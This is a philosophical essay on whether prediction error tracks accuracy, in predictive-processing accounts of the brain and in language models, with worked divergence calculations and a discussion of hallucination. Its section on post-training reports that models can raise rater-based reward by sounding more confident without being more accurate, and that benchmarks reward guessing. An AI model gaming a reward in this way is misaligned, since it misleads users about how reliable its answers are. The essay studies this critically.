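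A system may also reach the lowest free energy it can and still be badly wrong because the estimates available to it are too simple. One common simplification, the mean-field approximation, treats the hidden causes as independent and estimates them one at a time. Suppose the dog and its owner only ever go out together. Given the neighbour's evidence, her model implies that they are equally likely to be both at home or both out. She can't represent this if she has to estimate the dog's location and the owner's separately. Giving each an even chance of being at home would imply a 25% chance that the dog was out alone, which has zero probability in her model, so the divergence would be infinite.

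The best she can do is to be certain that both are at home, or certain that both are out. Either way the divergence is ln 2, about 0.69 nats, and no other estimate available to her has a lower one. She is completely confident about something to which her own model gives even odds, and she can't detect the mistake by trying out alternatives.

Brains may have a limitation of this kind. Hohwy notes that predictive coding relies on the assumption that posterior distributions have a single peak. He quotes Friston's observation that people looking at an ambiguous figure switch between two interpretations and don't settle on a mixture, which suggests that the brain's estimate has one peak at a time. If a viewer's model makes the two interpretations equally probable, each perception is a misrepresentation on Kiefer and Hohwy's measure. The switching may give the viewer some sign of this, but at any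 moment her current interpretation can fit the figure as well as the other one would.

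## Whether low internal error means accuracy about the world

A system with no internal error would still be only as accurate as its model. The neighbour who hears a bark could reason perfectly from her priors and likelihoods and conclude that the dog is probably on a walk, even though it is in its pen almost every evening. Kiefer and Hohwy accept that a system with zero internal divergence avoids misrepresentation only relative to the world as its own model represents it. They therefore add a second measure for errors about the actual world, and argue that the two tend to agree.

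### The external measure

The second measure compares the model with the actual probabilities of the causes, which Kiefer and Hohwy call c(h):

KL(p(h|e)||c(h)).

Here p(h|e) is again the posterior that follows from the system's own model. We can take the actual probabilities to be how often each cause is present in circumstances of the same kind. For the neighbour, those circumstances include having just heard a bark. On any particular evening the dog is either in its pen or out, so even a perfect model will sometimes favour a false hypothesis. They say the best we can hope for is a model that usually gives the true causes a high probability.

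Suppose the dog's owner has hurt his knee, and the dog now goes out on only one evening in 28. The neighbour hasn't noticed and still gives walks a prior of 0.3, but she is right that the probability of a bark is 0.2 in the pen and 0.6 on a walk. Over 28 evenings we would expect 27 × 0.2 = 5.4 barks from the pen and 0.6 from a walk. Given a bark, the actual probabilities are therefore 0.9 for the pen and 0.1 for a walk. Her model's posterior is 0.4375 and 0.5625, so the external divergence is

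0.4375 × ln(0.4375 / 0.9) + 0.5625 × ln(0.5625 / 0.1) = 0.656 nats.

Her own estimate, 0.8 and 0.2, counted as an error because it differed from this posterior. But it is much closer to the actual probabilities:

0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.1) = 0.044 nats.

If she thought harder and removed her internal error, her divergence from the actual probabilities would be about fifteen times as large.

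| Estimate (pen, walk) | Divergence from her model's posterior | Divergence from the actual probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.276 | 0.044 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.053 | 0.311 |
| 0.4375, 0.5625 | 0 | 0.656 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.275 | 1.758 |

Someone who gave the pen a probability of only 0.1 would have almost the same internal error as the neighbour but would be far less accurate, and reasoning better would make her more accurate. So whether removing internal error improves accuracy depends on which side of the posterior the truth lies on.

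The last column compares the neighbour's estimate directly with the actual probabilities, as we must to find out how accurate her opinion is. Kiefer and Hohwy's external measure is slightly different because it assesses the model, so it would be 0.656 in every row.

Two faults can offset each other regularly as well as by luck. Perhaps the neighbour habitually multiplies the odds in favour of the pen by a little over five. As long as her prior for walks is too high, this habit offsets most of the error. If she corrected the prior and kept the habit, she would give the pen a probability of about 0.98 after a bark, and her divergence from the actual probabilities would be 0.049, slightly larger than before. Correcting either fault alone makes her less accurate after a bark, and she has to correct both to get the probabilities right.

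### What the world supervises

An outside observer could in principle work out the external measure, though the actual probabilities would be hard to discover. The system itself can't use that measure. Kiefer and Hohwy argue that the system can use the internal measure, and that this measure is very likely to track the external one over time because the world provides the training signal for learning.

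In machine learning, a supervised system learns from correct answers that people provide, such as a label for each picture. Nobody provides these for a brain, but Kiefer and Hohwy think sensory input can guide learning in a similar way. The input contains far more information than a set of labels would, much of it in correlations. Patches of light and dark tend to occur together as edges, edges as shapes, and shapes as objects. A system with several levels can learn these patterns one level at a time, and its priors also come from the world, through its earlier inferences.

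Sensory input can also put pressure on the neighbour's model. The model implies a bark on 32% of evenings, but she actually hears one on about 21%, so her average surprise is higher than it needs to be. Over many evenings, her free energy divides into three parts:

average free energy = average internal divergence + KL(c(e)||p(e)) + constant,

where c(e) gives the actual frequencies of the inputs and p(e) the frequencies her model predicts. The constant is how unpredictable the inputs are in themselves, which she can't change by learning. The middle term compares actual and predicted inputs, and is essentially the measure that Hinton and Sejnowski proposed in 1983 and that Kiefer and Hohwy rejected.

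This sum doesn't include the actual probabilities of the causes. Learning can make the model more accurate about causes only to the extent that a better match to the inputs requires it.

For the neighbour, low internal error does not mean accuracy about the world. She could bring the predicted frequency of barks down to 21% by lowering her prior for walks to the correct value, one in 28. She could also keep her prior, lower the likelihood of a bark from the pen from 0.2 to about 0.049, and raise the likelihoods of other sounds to compensate. Both models would then predict the sounds equally well. After a bark, the first gives the pen a probability of 0.9 and the second only 0.16. The second model's external divergence is 1.511, up from 0.656 before she learned anything.

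More evidence would help her. If she could also see the street and hear the garden gate, a model with the wrong prior would have to make several false predictions about how what she sees and hears go together. Kiefer and Hohwy point out that the higher levels of a brain's model combine information from several senses and different times, so there is good reason to expect learning to improve accuracy in a rich environment. But that improvement comes from the variety of the evidence. Low internal divergence shows only that the system has applied its model well.

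### Different causes behind the same observations

Kiefer and Hohwy reject Hinton and Sejnowski's measure because it can't distinguish between networks of causes that produce the same inputs, but they also say that in real cases the chance that two different networks would produce the same inputs is negligible. These claims are compatible, because a match between predicted and actual inputs could be a poor definition of accuracy and still be good evidence of it. But some differences in structure can't be detected from any number of observations.

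Imagine another street, where on some evenings a cat sits on a fence (A), a dog barks (B) and a baby wakes (C). The cat might make the dog bark, and the barking might wake the baby, which is a causal chain, A→B→C. Or the barking might bring out the cat and wake the baby, which is a fork, A←B→C. A resident knows which of these things happened each evening, but not in what order.

In the chain, the cat appears on half of all evenings. The dog barks with a probability of 0.8 if the cat is there and 0.2 if it isn't, and the baby wakes with a probability of 0.9 if the dog barks and 0.1 if it doesn't. In the fork, the dog barks on half of all evenings. The cat then appears with a probability of 0.8 if the dog barks and 0.2 if it doesn't, and the baby wakes with the same probabilities as before. In both structures, the probability that all three things happen is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The structures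 also agree on the other seven combinations, so the resident couldn't find out which is right by recording how often each combination occurs, even over fifty years.

She could find out by acting. When she puts the cat on the fence herself, the dog will bark more often if the cat causes the barking, but not if the barking brings out the cat.

| What the resident does | Probability that the baby wakes: chain | Probability that the baby wakes: fork |
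| --- | --- | --- |
| Puts the cat on the fence | 0.74 | 0.5 |
| Keeps the cat indoors | 0.26 | 0.5 |

Some actions would not help her decide between the hypotheses. For example, both predict that the cat and the dog would behave no differently if she woke the baby herself. She also has to distinguish evenings when she moved the cat from evenings when it came by itself, or her experiments will only confuse her records. And many causes, such as the weather, are beyond her control.

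Ramstead and colleagues emphasise that an active organism samples the world selectively, but here the resident has to change something, not just choose where to look. She also has no particular reason to try, because both models produce the same prediction error on her ordinary evenings.

The example also raises a problem for the external measure. Suppose the cat causes the barking, but the resident's model has the fork. When the baby wakes, the model correctly gives a probability of 0.74 that the cat is on the fence, and every other inference from one event to another is also correct. The external divergence is therefore zero, even though the model reverses a cause and its effect.

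So the probabilities alone don't always determine the structure of a model. But Kiefer and Hohwy also suggest, provisionally, that two models resemble each other only if there is a homomorphism (a mapping that preserves the arrows) between their graphs. If the mapping has to pair each event with its counterpart, the fork doesn't meet this requirement. The requirement seems too strict, though, because the fork correctly represents barking as waking the baby.

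The comparison would be better if it included the results of actions. After someone puts the cat on the fence, the resident's model gives the baby a 0.5 chance of waking when the actual chance is 0.74, a divergence of 0.131 nats. Kiefer and Hohwy's definition might allow this broader comparison, since it refers to the probabilities that causes "determine over one another", which one could read as covering the results of interventions.

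### Models with missing hypotheses

Calculating the external divergence requires two distributions over the same hypotheses. This requirement is easy to overlook in the dog example, because both the model and the world contain a pen and a walk. It matters for the model with a single "dog-or-sheep" hypothesis, which Kiefer and Hohwy use to argue that ignorance and misrepresentation do not differ deeply.

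Suppose that, given a dim shape at dusk, the actual probabilities are 0.5 for a dog, 0.3 for a sheep and 0.2 for a bush. The simple model assigns 0.8 to "dog-or-sheep" and 0.2 to "bush". If we add the actual probabilities for dogs and sheep together, the model is exactly right. If we instead divide its 0.8 equally between dogs and sheep, the divergence is 0.026. The model gives no basis for choosing between these methods, because it doesn't specify how likely dogs are compared with sheep.

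An omission can also count as a small error or an infinite one, depending on which distribution we put first in the divergence. A model of the first dog with no hypothesis about walks would give the pen a probability of 1. Its external divergence would be ln(1 / 0.9), or 0.105, which is lower than the neighbour's 0.656. If we instead calculated KL(c(h)||p(h|e)), the divergence would be infinite, because the model gives zero probability to something that happens a tenth of the time.

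Kiefer and Hohwy concede that "dog-or-sheep" and "sheep" may explain the input from a sheep equally well in poor light. They expect the two to differ over time, because the simpler model can't predict how the input will change as conditions change. Models that are too simple and models that fit chance patterns both make worse predictions, so they expect both to have higher internal and external divergences on average.

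They also distinguish a disjunctive hypothesis from a disjunction of hypotheses. Someone with separate hypotheses for dogs and sheep can be unsure which animal is there until it barks, while someone with only a "dog-or-sheep" hypothesis has no such uncertainty to resolve. This useful distinction explains why the simple model makes a real mistake when it fits a single bell curve to the muzzles of both animals.

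But the claim about the internal divergence seems wrong. Suppose dogs and sheep are equally common, with muzzles averaging 10 and 20 centimetres and a standard deviation of 1 centimetre for each. If the simple model has only one hypothesis about what the animal is, its estimate and its posterior must both give that hypothesis a probability of 1, so the internal divergence is zero for every animal. A model with two hypotheses can make mistakes in choosing between them, so its internal divergence may well be higher.

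The simple model is worse at predicting muzzle lengths. Their average surprise is about 0.94 nats higher under its best single bell curve than under a model with the two correct curves. This difference is the divergence between the actual and predicted distributions of lengths, so the measure that Kiefer and Hohwy reject reveals a fault that their internal measure does not.

A system can therefore reduce its internal error by having fewer hypotheses. Learning can have a similar effect, because changing the model so that its posterior is easier to approximate can lower free energy even if the model then fits the inputs slightly less well. So a low internal divergence may mean only that the model is simple.

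Kiefer and Hohwy are right that ignorance often leads to false expectations, but the difference between ignorance and error seems more important than they suggest, at least for a system trying to improve, because the two need different remedies. Someone who has the right hypothesis but picks a wrong one can correct the mistake by reconsidering the evidence, while someone who lacks the right hypothesis has to form a new one, which better reasoning with the old model won't provide.

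### Whether the divergence is only covariance

The objection that a divergence has nothing to do with content depends partly on a mathematical claim. Kirchhoff and Robertson say that relative entropy, which is another name for the KL divergence, turns out through some additional steps to be the same as covariance. The most natural way to get from one to the other is through mutual information, which measures how much one variable tells us about another. Mutual information is itself a KL divergence. It compares the actual joint distribution of two variables with the distribution they would have if they were independent:

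I(X;Y) = KL(p(x,y)||p(x)p(y)).

But this is a special case. *Shannon Entropy and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, a chapter on information theory, introduces the divergence as a measure of the discrepancy between two distributions, and mutual information as something two random variables share. The internal measure is of the first kind, because on a given evening it compares two distributions for a single variable, the dog's location, with the evidence held fixed.

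In the neighbour's original model, the mutual information between the dog's location and whether it barks is about 0.075 nats. This number stays the same whatever she concludes from a bark, but her internal divergence depends on her conclusion and can take any value from zero upwards.

Getting from mutual information to covariance requires a further assumption. If two variables jointly follow a bell curve, their correlation determines their mutual information, but this isn't true in general. For example, if X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and Y is the square of X, then X determines Y, but their covariance is zero. The chapter likewise compares mutual information to a nonlinear version of autocovariance (the covariance between a process and its own past) without treating the two as the same.

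Divergence and covariance are not the same in general. Suppose the correct posteriors for the pen on three evenings are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and someone's estimates are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The estimates are perfectly correlated with the posteriors, but every one of them is wrong, and the divergence on the first evening is 0.382. If the posterior and the estimate were both 0.6 every evening, the divergence would always be zero, and so would the covariance, because neither would vary.

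But Kirchhoff and Robertson's conclusion that a divergence can't supply content doesn't depend on this claim. A divergence between two distributions is no more a fact about content than a covariance is. We can see why in the neighbour's model. Suppose we didn't know which of her two hypotheses was about the pen, and chose the pairing with the smaller external divergence. The correct pairing gives a divergence of 0.656. If we pair her "walk" hypothesis with the pen and her "pen" hypothesis with the walk, it falls to 0.381. We would conclude that by "walk" she means the pen, and her mistake would look smaller than it is.

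So something else must determine what each hypothesis is about before a divergence can measure error. For Kiefer and Hohwy, this is the hypothesis's role in a model that, as a whole, resembles the world. The "walk" hypothesis also predicts an empty pen and footsteps in the street, and these connections would no longer fit if we swapped the labels.

Someone who rejects the resemblance view will not accept this reply. According to Ramstead and colleagues, error arises only in somebody's use of a map. Kiefer and Hohwy could largely agree, since they also require the system to exploit the resemblance. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the brain contains a map at all. In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston says that the brain looks "as if" it were making sense of its input under a generative model, and he treats this as a mathematical equivalence open to more than one interpretation. If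 so, calculating divergences won't settle which interpretation is correct.

### Accuracy as a function of the model

Pain and Mann, in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, also separate the source of a model's content from what keeps the model accurate. They think a model gets its content by resembling the world, and that error signals help to improve it. Predictions and prediction errors instead get their content from their function. A prediction is about conditions that matter to the success of the part of the system that receives it, and a prediction error is about how far off a prediction was.

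One advantage of this division is that it avoids circularity. If a model had content only because error signals corrected it, and those signals were about the model's errors, neither the content nor the signals could come first. Pain and Mann suggest that an animal might be born with a model that resembles its surroundings very loosely, and that experience then improves it.

They also give a reason to expect low error and accuracy to occur together. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food has a model of the lever because that model helped it get food. They say that a model's function is, at a minimum, to minimise prediction error. Following Hohwy, they hold that minimising this error also increases the mutual information between the model and the world, and they conclude that the model's function is equally to represent the world accurately.

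Conclusions can have high mutual information with the world and still be wrong, though. If someone concluded "pen" whenever the dog was out and "walk" whenever it was in, their conclusions would have as much mutual information with the dog's location as those of someone who was always right. Pain and Mann mention cases in which reducing error makes a model less accurate, including the rubber hand illusion, in which people come to feel that a fake hand is their own.

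Their main example is someone who wakes at night, mistakes clothes on a chair for a sinister figure, and discovers the mistake by turning on the light. Someone who hid under the blankets instead would also avoid further prediction error, but would still believe the figure was there.

Error can also fall because the rat changes the world to match its prediction. To press the lever, the rat predicts the sensations of a pressed lever and then moves until it has them. On Pain and Mann's interpretation, the prediction at first misrepresents the lever as already pressed, and this misrepresentation causes the rat to act. They note an alternative on which the prediction is about the near future and the rat makes it true. On either view, the error falls because the lever has moved, so the fall doesn't show that the rat's original representation of the lever was accurate.

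In his 2021 paper, Hohwy traces the standard for inference to what a system needs to exist. He starts from the idea that a living thing persists by returning to a limited range of states. A fish stays in water, and would soon die if it spent equal time in every possible state. The states a system tends to occupy define its model, and the others count as surprising. To persist, the system must avoid surprise, which it does by minimising free energy. Hohwy calls this self-evidencing, because the system gathers evidence for its own model by continuing to exist.

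If this is right, a system has to approximate Bayesian inference to survive, and that requirement sets a standard for its inferences without a teacher or an interpreter. This gives some reason to count the neighbour's departure from her posterior as a mistake and not just a difference.

It gives much less reason to think that her posterior is accurate. Hohwy defines surprise relative to a given generative model, and a posterior calculated from that model inherits its faults. This means p can be wrong about the causes of sensations, even though he calls it the "true but unknown" posterior over them. The neighbour can be wrong about the dog for years while staying alive and within her usual range of states. Her survival would test her model only if something important to her depended on where the dog was.

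Hohwy defends the free energy principle as an analysis of what it is for a self-organising system to exist, without claiming to show that it is true of the world. He says such an analysis needs no empirical evidence. But it therefore can't establish that internal error tracks external error, which depends on facts about particular surroundings. The neighbour's model may have been accurate until the owner hurt his knee, and the concept of a self-organising system doesn't determine how long she will take to find out.

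## What prediction error measures in a language model

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also learn by reducing prediction error, but they learn to predict text. They sometimes hallucinate, producing fluent text that presents a false or unsupported claim as fact. Whether a hallucination is a misrepresentation depends partly on what the model's prediction error measures.

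### The training loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For example, "statistical relationship" might become "stat", "istical" and "relationship" (Williams, 2025, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*). Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. During pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that comes next in a real document. It then adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of the connections in its network, to make that token more probable in that context.

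The error for one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.5, the error is 0.69 nats, and if it gave it 0.01, the error is 4.61. Adding up the errors for all the tokens in a document gives the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the whole document. The training loss is the average of this over documents:

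loss = −Σ t(x) log m(x),

where t(x) is the frequency of document x in the kind of text that developers use for training, and m(x) is the model's probability for it. Adding and subtracting Σ t(x) log t(x) splits the loss into two parts:

loss = −Σ t(x) log t(x) + Σ t(x) log [t(x) / m(x)].

The first part is the entropy of the text, or how unpredictable it is in itself. The second is a KL divergence, so

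loss = entropy of the text + KL(text||model).

Training can't change the entropy of the text, so it can lower the loss only by bringing the model's probabilities closer to the frequencies in the text. Like the measure that Hinton and Sejnowski proposed in 1983, the loss compares a model's predictions with its inputs and leaves out the causes of those inputs. The loss on a sentence about the capital of Poland is calculated the same way whether the sentence is true or false.

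### Texts that are partly false

Suppose that 60% of the texts containing a certain sentence complete it truly, and the other 40% all complete it with the same falsehood. A model that gives the two completions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 matches the text exactly, so its divergence is zero. If the software picks completions at random in proportion to these probabilities, the model will be wrong 40% of the time. A model that gives the true completion a probability of 0.99 will be wrong only 1% of the time, but its divergence is

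0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.99) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.01) = 1.175 nats.

| Probability of the true completion | Loss | Divergence from the text | How often the model is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.673 | 0 | 40% |
| 0.7 | 0.696 | 0.023 | 30% |
| 0.99 | 1.848 | 1.175 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.424 | 0.751 | 90% |

By this measure, even a model that is wrong nine times out of ten does better than the one that is nearly always right.

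The way the software picks completions also matters. If it always picked the most probable one, the first model would always be right about this sentence, but it would always be wrong wherever the falsehood was more common. A probability of 0.4 for the false completion is a fair description of the text, and the model's output is false only when the software picks that completion. The software is like a forecaster who thinks rain is 40% likely each day and announces rain on four days out of ten, chosen at random, without ever mentioning the 40%.

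The preceding words can improve a model's predictions. Suppose half the texts come from careful writers, who complete the sentence truly 95% of the time, and half from careless ones, who do so 25% of the time. Overall, 60% of the completions are still true. Telling the two kinds of writer apart lowers a model's average loss from 0.673 to 0.380, so training pushes the model to learn the difference. It will then be right 95% of the time after a careful passage and 25% of the time after a careless one, even though the fact is the same.

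### How a language model differs from a predictive brain

A predictive brain predicts the input its surroundings are causing now, while a language model in training predicts text that people wrote at many different times and places. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, compare this to a life spent overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes to different speakers in a different year. A listener who heard a woman draw her sword and denounce heretics couldn't tell whether this was history, fantasy or a video game. They think we should expect some hallucinations from a system that has to predict text with so little context.

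A brain also keeps receiving input that can contradict its predictions. A person who reaches for a light switch that isn't there feels only the wall. When a language model generates text, the software picks a token and adds it to the input, and the model predicts the next token from the longer text. This process doesn't compare the chosen token with the world or with another text. If the model has just produced "The capital of Poland is Kraków", it has to continue from that sentence, and its training favours continuations that fit. Kulveit and colleagues liken this to a person who can't distinguish their own actions from outside influences.

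The user may answer that the capital is Warsaw. The model assigns a probability to each word of that answer, so we could calculate a prediction error, but ordinary chat software doesn't use it. The correction affects the model only by becoming part of the text it continues.

A viewer who keeps finding cows in a field comes to expect cows there, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The model can adjust within a conversation because the earlier exchange is part of its input, but the next conversation starts from the same weights unless developers have trained it further.

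A language model also has no obvious counterpart to the recognition distribution, q(h), which is a predictive brain's estimate of the causes of its input. The brain's average free energy includes the divergence of q(h) from the true posterior. A language model's loss has no such term, because the network computes the probability of the next token directly and the training doesn't specify any causes.

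The network's activity may still carry information about causes, such as whether the writer is a lawyer or a child. Kulveit and colleagues cite work that describes error reduction in language models as approximate Bayesian inference. But to apply Kiefer and Hohwy's internal measure, we would need a separate generative model whose posterior the network's estimate could fail to match.

We could construct a substitute from outside the model. A language model gives a probability to every whole text, so we could use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each candidate for a missing word, given the words before and after it. We could then ask the model which word is missing. If its answers differed from the calculated probabilities, they would be inconsistent with the model's own probabilities for whole texts. But neither pretraining nor ordinary generation includes this comparison.

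### Learning without acting

Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues argue in *Generating meaning* that action is an important difference between brains and generative AI. Living organisms have to control the sensory consequences of their actions, and they constantly test their models by intervening in the world. Generative AI systems learn passively, so on this view they lack something essential to genuine understanding. *Shared worlds, shared minds* adds that even perception depends on action, since an action such as an eye movement typically precedes a sensation.

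Kulveit and colleagues reply that the difference is one of degree. A language model affects the world when people follow its plans or publish its text, and some of these effects end up in the documents that developers use to train later models. The model mainly lacks fast feedback on the effects of its outputs. Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to tighten this feedback loop for commercial reasons. A model that can run programs or search the web already receives some results of its actions.

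The example of the cat and the dog is a good test of this disagreement. The resident had to put the cat on the fence herself to find out whether it made the dog bark, but if she wrote up the experiment, a language model could learn the result from her report. During passive training, a model can therefore learn about causes as long as somebody has done the right experiment and described it, but it can't choose an experiment that would expose its own mistake. This limit seems a more serious obstacle to detecting errors than to having contents that can be wrong.

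### What post-training adds

Developers usually train a language model further after pretraining. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Williams describes, people say which of two responses they prefer. A second network learns to predict their preferences, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to produce responses that this network scores highly.

The highest-scoring model no longer has to match the text. If people always preferred the true completion in the earlier example, that model would produce it every time, even though its divergence from the text would be infinite. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that post-training reduces some errors that models pick up from text, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

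But people can only reward truth when they recognise it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the network trained on their preferences inherits this bias. A language model can then raise its score by sounding more certain without becoming more accurate.

### Whether the target is text or the world

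If the model's target is text, many hallucinations are not errors. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, one speaker considers a language model that produces the sentence "the earth is flat". He says that people who know the sentence is false can call it a hallucination, but that by the model's own standard it is predicting the next tokens well.

The 60/40 example supports him where a falsehood is common in the text, but his point works less well for invented details. If every document that mentions a woman's birthday gives it as 12 March and the model produces 7 March, the model is wrong about the text as well as about the woman.

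Texts are also the right standard for some subjects. A reader commenting on the dialogue points out that someone who believes Santa Claus is green and furry will make bad predictions about what other people say about him. But we want a model to be right about Warsaw and Kraków themselves, not just about what people write about them. If the model's target is the world, we need an explanation of what makes the world its target.

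In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant argues that language models represent a class of appropriate linguistic productions that their makers construct, rather than representing the world directly. On this view, a false answer could be an error if the makers' standard of appropriateness excluded it. Error would then depend on a standard set by people, which naturalistic theories of content try to avoid.

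**Williams on exploited resemblance.** Williams asks whether structural resemblance could give a language model contents about the world. He begins with a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages passing through it. The octopus can reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never had any contact with a coconut. Bender and Koller think a language model trained only on text is in the same position.

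Some researchers have answered that the internal states of language models do resemble the world. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, for example, found dimensions of a model's activity along which the events in its input were ordered by date. Williams agrees that this is a structural resemblance but denies that it is enough for representation. Patterns in text also resemble the world, since people tend to use the words for similar colours in similar contexts. A model might rely on its resemblance to patterns of word use, and resemble the colours themselves only as a side effect.

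Following Shea, he also requires that the model exploit the resemblance. The model's success must depend on that resemblance, as the rat's does, and its processing must be sensitive to the relations among its internal states.

Williams describes some evidence of this sensitivity from an experiment by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick. They found that a model answered a question about Poland's capital partly by adding a certain vector, or list of numbers, to its internal activity. When they added the same vector while the model was processing "China", it moved towards "Beijing", and with "Somalia" it moved towards "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so this can't be the whole mechanism, but the results suggest that relations among the model's states can affect its answers.

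It is harder to tell whether a model's success depends on its match with the world, because we first have to define success. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and still write "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" would then predict the next word correctly despite being wrong about the capital.

Williams chooses between these standards by looking at what shaped the model's behaviour, as Shea does for animals. Pretraining reinforced "Warsaw" because that word came next in the text, and it would have reinforced a common falsehood in the same way. Human feedback can reinforce an answer because it is true. He concludes that a model with only pretraining has the task of producing probable text, while a model with suitable post-training can have tasks that involve getting facts right. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*,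 also distinguishes positions on plain language models from positions on chatbots trained on feedback.

A pretrained model may still represent the world. Williams suggests that it might represent the actual capitals as a step towards predicting text. For example, to continue an essay by someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the true capital and then adjust for the writer's likely mistakes. A model could also predict text directly from which words occur together.

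He proposes an experiment to find out which of these a model does. The two structures sometimes differ. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Researchers could alter a model's internal states to fit either the actual capitals or the word patterns better, and see which change improved its performance more. For a pretrained model, better performance would mean more accurate predictions of text, even when the text was false.

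Yida Chen and colleagues have done part of this. When they pushed two models' internal states away from those that matched a city's actual location, the models became worse at naming the city's country. But Williams points out that both models had only pretraining, so the researchers should have measured success against the text rather than the facts. They also didn't compare this effect with the effect of disturbing the states' match to word patterns.

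Williams's use of training history is a good answer to the octopus example, because it doesn't require the model to have encountered a coconut. But it faces the disjunction problem again. If raters approve convincing false answers as well as true ones, feedback reinforces both, and the task could be *answer truly* or *answer in a way that raters accept*. He could reply that raters approve most answers because they are true, much as frogs benefit from snapping at dark specks because most of the specks are flies. That is plausible where raters check the facts, but less so for obscure questions, where they may be able to judge only how an answer sounds.

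### Whether hallucinations are "bullshit"

Another response is that language models don't aim at truth. As *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* reports, Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that models such as ChatGPT produce what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, meaning statements made without regard for truth. They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about what one is doing. They think ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit and possibly hard bullshit.

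The training loss partly supports the claim about indifference to truth, because pretraining treats a true completion and an equally common false one alike. Post-training can treat them differently. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* also questions whether Frankfurt's category, which it describes as "moral-linguistic", applies to language models at all. The soft version avoids some of this objection because it doesn't require a model to intend anything. But rocks are also indifferent to truth, so the definition must be restricted to things that produce statements, and we would need to know whether a language model makes statements in the relevant sense.

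Even if the label fits, it doesn't follow that the outputs can't misrepresent anything. A student bluffing in an exam may not care whether the date she writes is right, but the date can still be wrong.

A language model produces its true and false statements by the same process, but that doesn't show it has nothing to be wrong about, so it isn't enough reason to reject the word "hallucination". If predictive processing is correct, accurate and mistaken perceptions also come from the same process. A viewer who mistakes a cow for a horse uses the same model, in the same way, as when the animal is a horse.

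### Why true text isn't enough

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would lead a model to make false statements even if every training document were true. As an example of this kind of error, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday, and the next document gives the right date. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its error is ln 365, or 5.9 nats. If it assigns "I don't know" a probability of 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly over the dates, its error is 10.5 nats. So guessing produces a lower average loss when documents usually state the date.

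Their main result relates generating text to an easier task, which is to sort statements into valid ones and errors. In a test of this task, half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors chosen at random. A language model can do the sorting if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. In the simplest case, without prompts, they show that

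error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of training text above the threshold and the share of the model's own output above it.

This follows from the two ways of sorting wrongly. Let a be the share of valid text at or below the threshold, and b the share of possible errors above it, so the sorting error is (a + b)/2. Each error above the threshold has a probability greater than 1/|E|, so these errors make up at least b of the model's output. At least a − δ of the output lies at or below the threshold. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that, so errors make up at least a − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding this to b gives the result.

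For example, if the sorting error is 0.2 and the last two terms are 0.01 each, at least 38% of what the model generates is false. The term |V|/|E| is small for birthdays, because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. Pretraining tends to make δ small too, since otherwise rescaling all the probabilities above the threshold would lower the loss.

A program that answered a few questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else would make no errors, but it would match the training text badly. Kalai and colleagues therefore think that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained.

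*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) predicts roughly how common hallucinations will be for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of a sample made up of items that appear only once to estimate how often the next observation will be new. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already given a lower limit on hallucination in a simpler setting, and the 2025 paper adds prompts and the option of saying "I don't know".

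The exact guarantee is weaker than this rule of thumb. With N training examples, and with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ share appearing once − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If the share is 20%, |E| is 364 and δ is zero, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%. With a hundred million, the guarantee rises to about 18%.

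These results don't settle whether the model's target is text or the world. Kalai and colleagues allow the errors to be any set of plausible statements that never occur in the training text, so people decide that the set should consist of falsehoods. If the training text contained no compliments, compliments could count as errors under the same mathematics.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

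"Why Language Models Hallucinate" suggests telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and scoring a right answer as one point, a wrong answer as minus nine and an abstention as zero. If the model were 60% confident, its expected score for answering would be 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points, so it would do better to abstain. At exactly 90% confidence, the expected score would be zero whether it answered or abstained.

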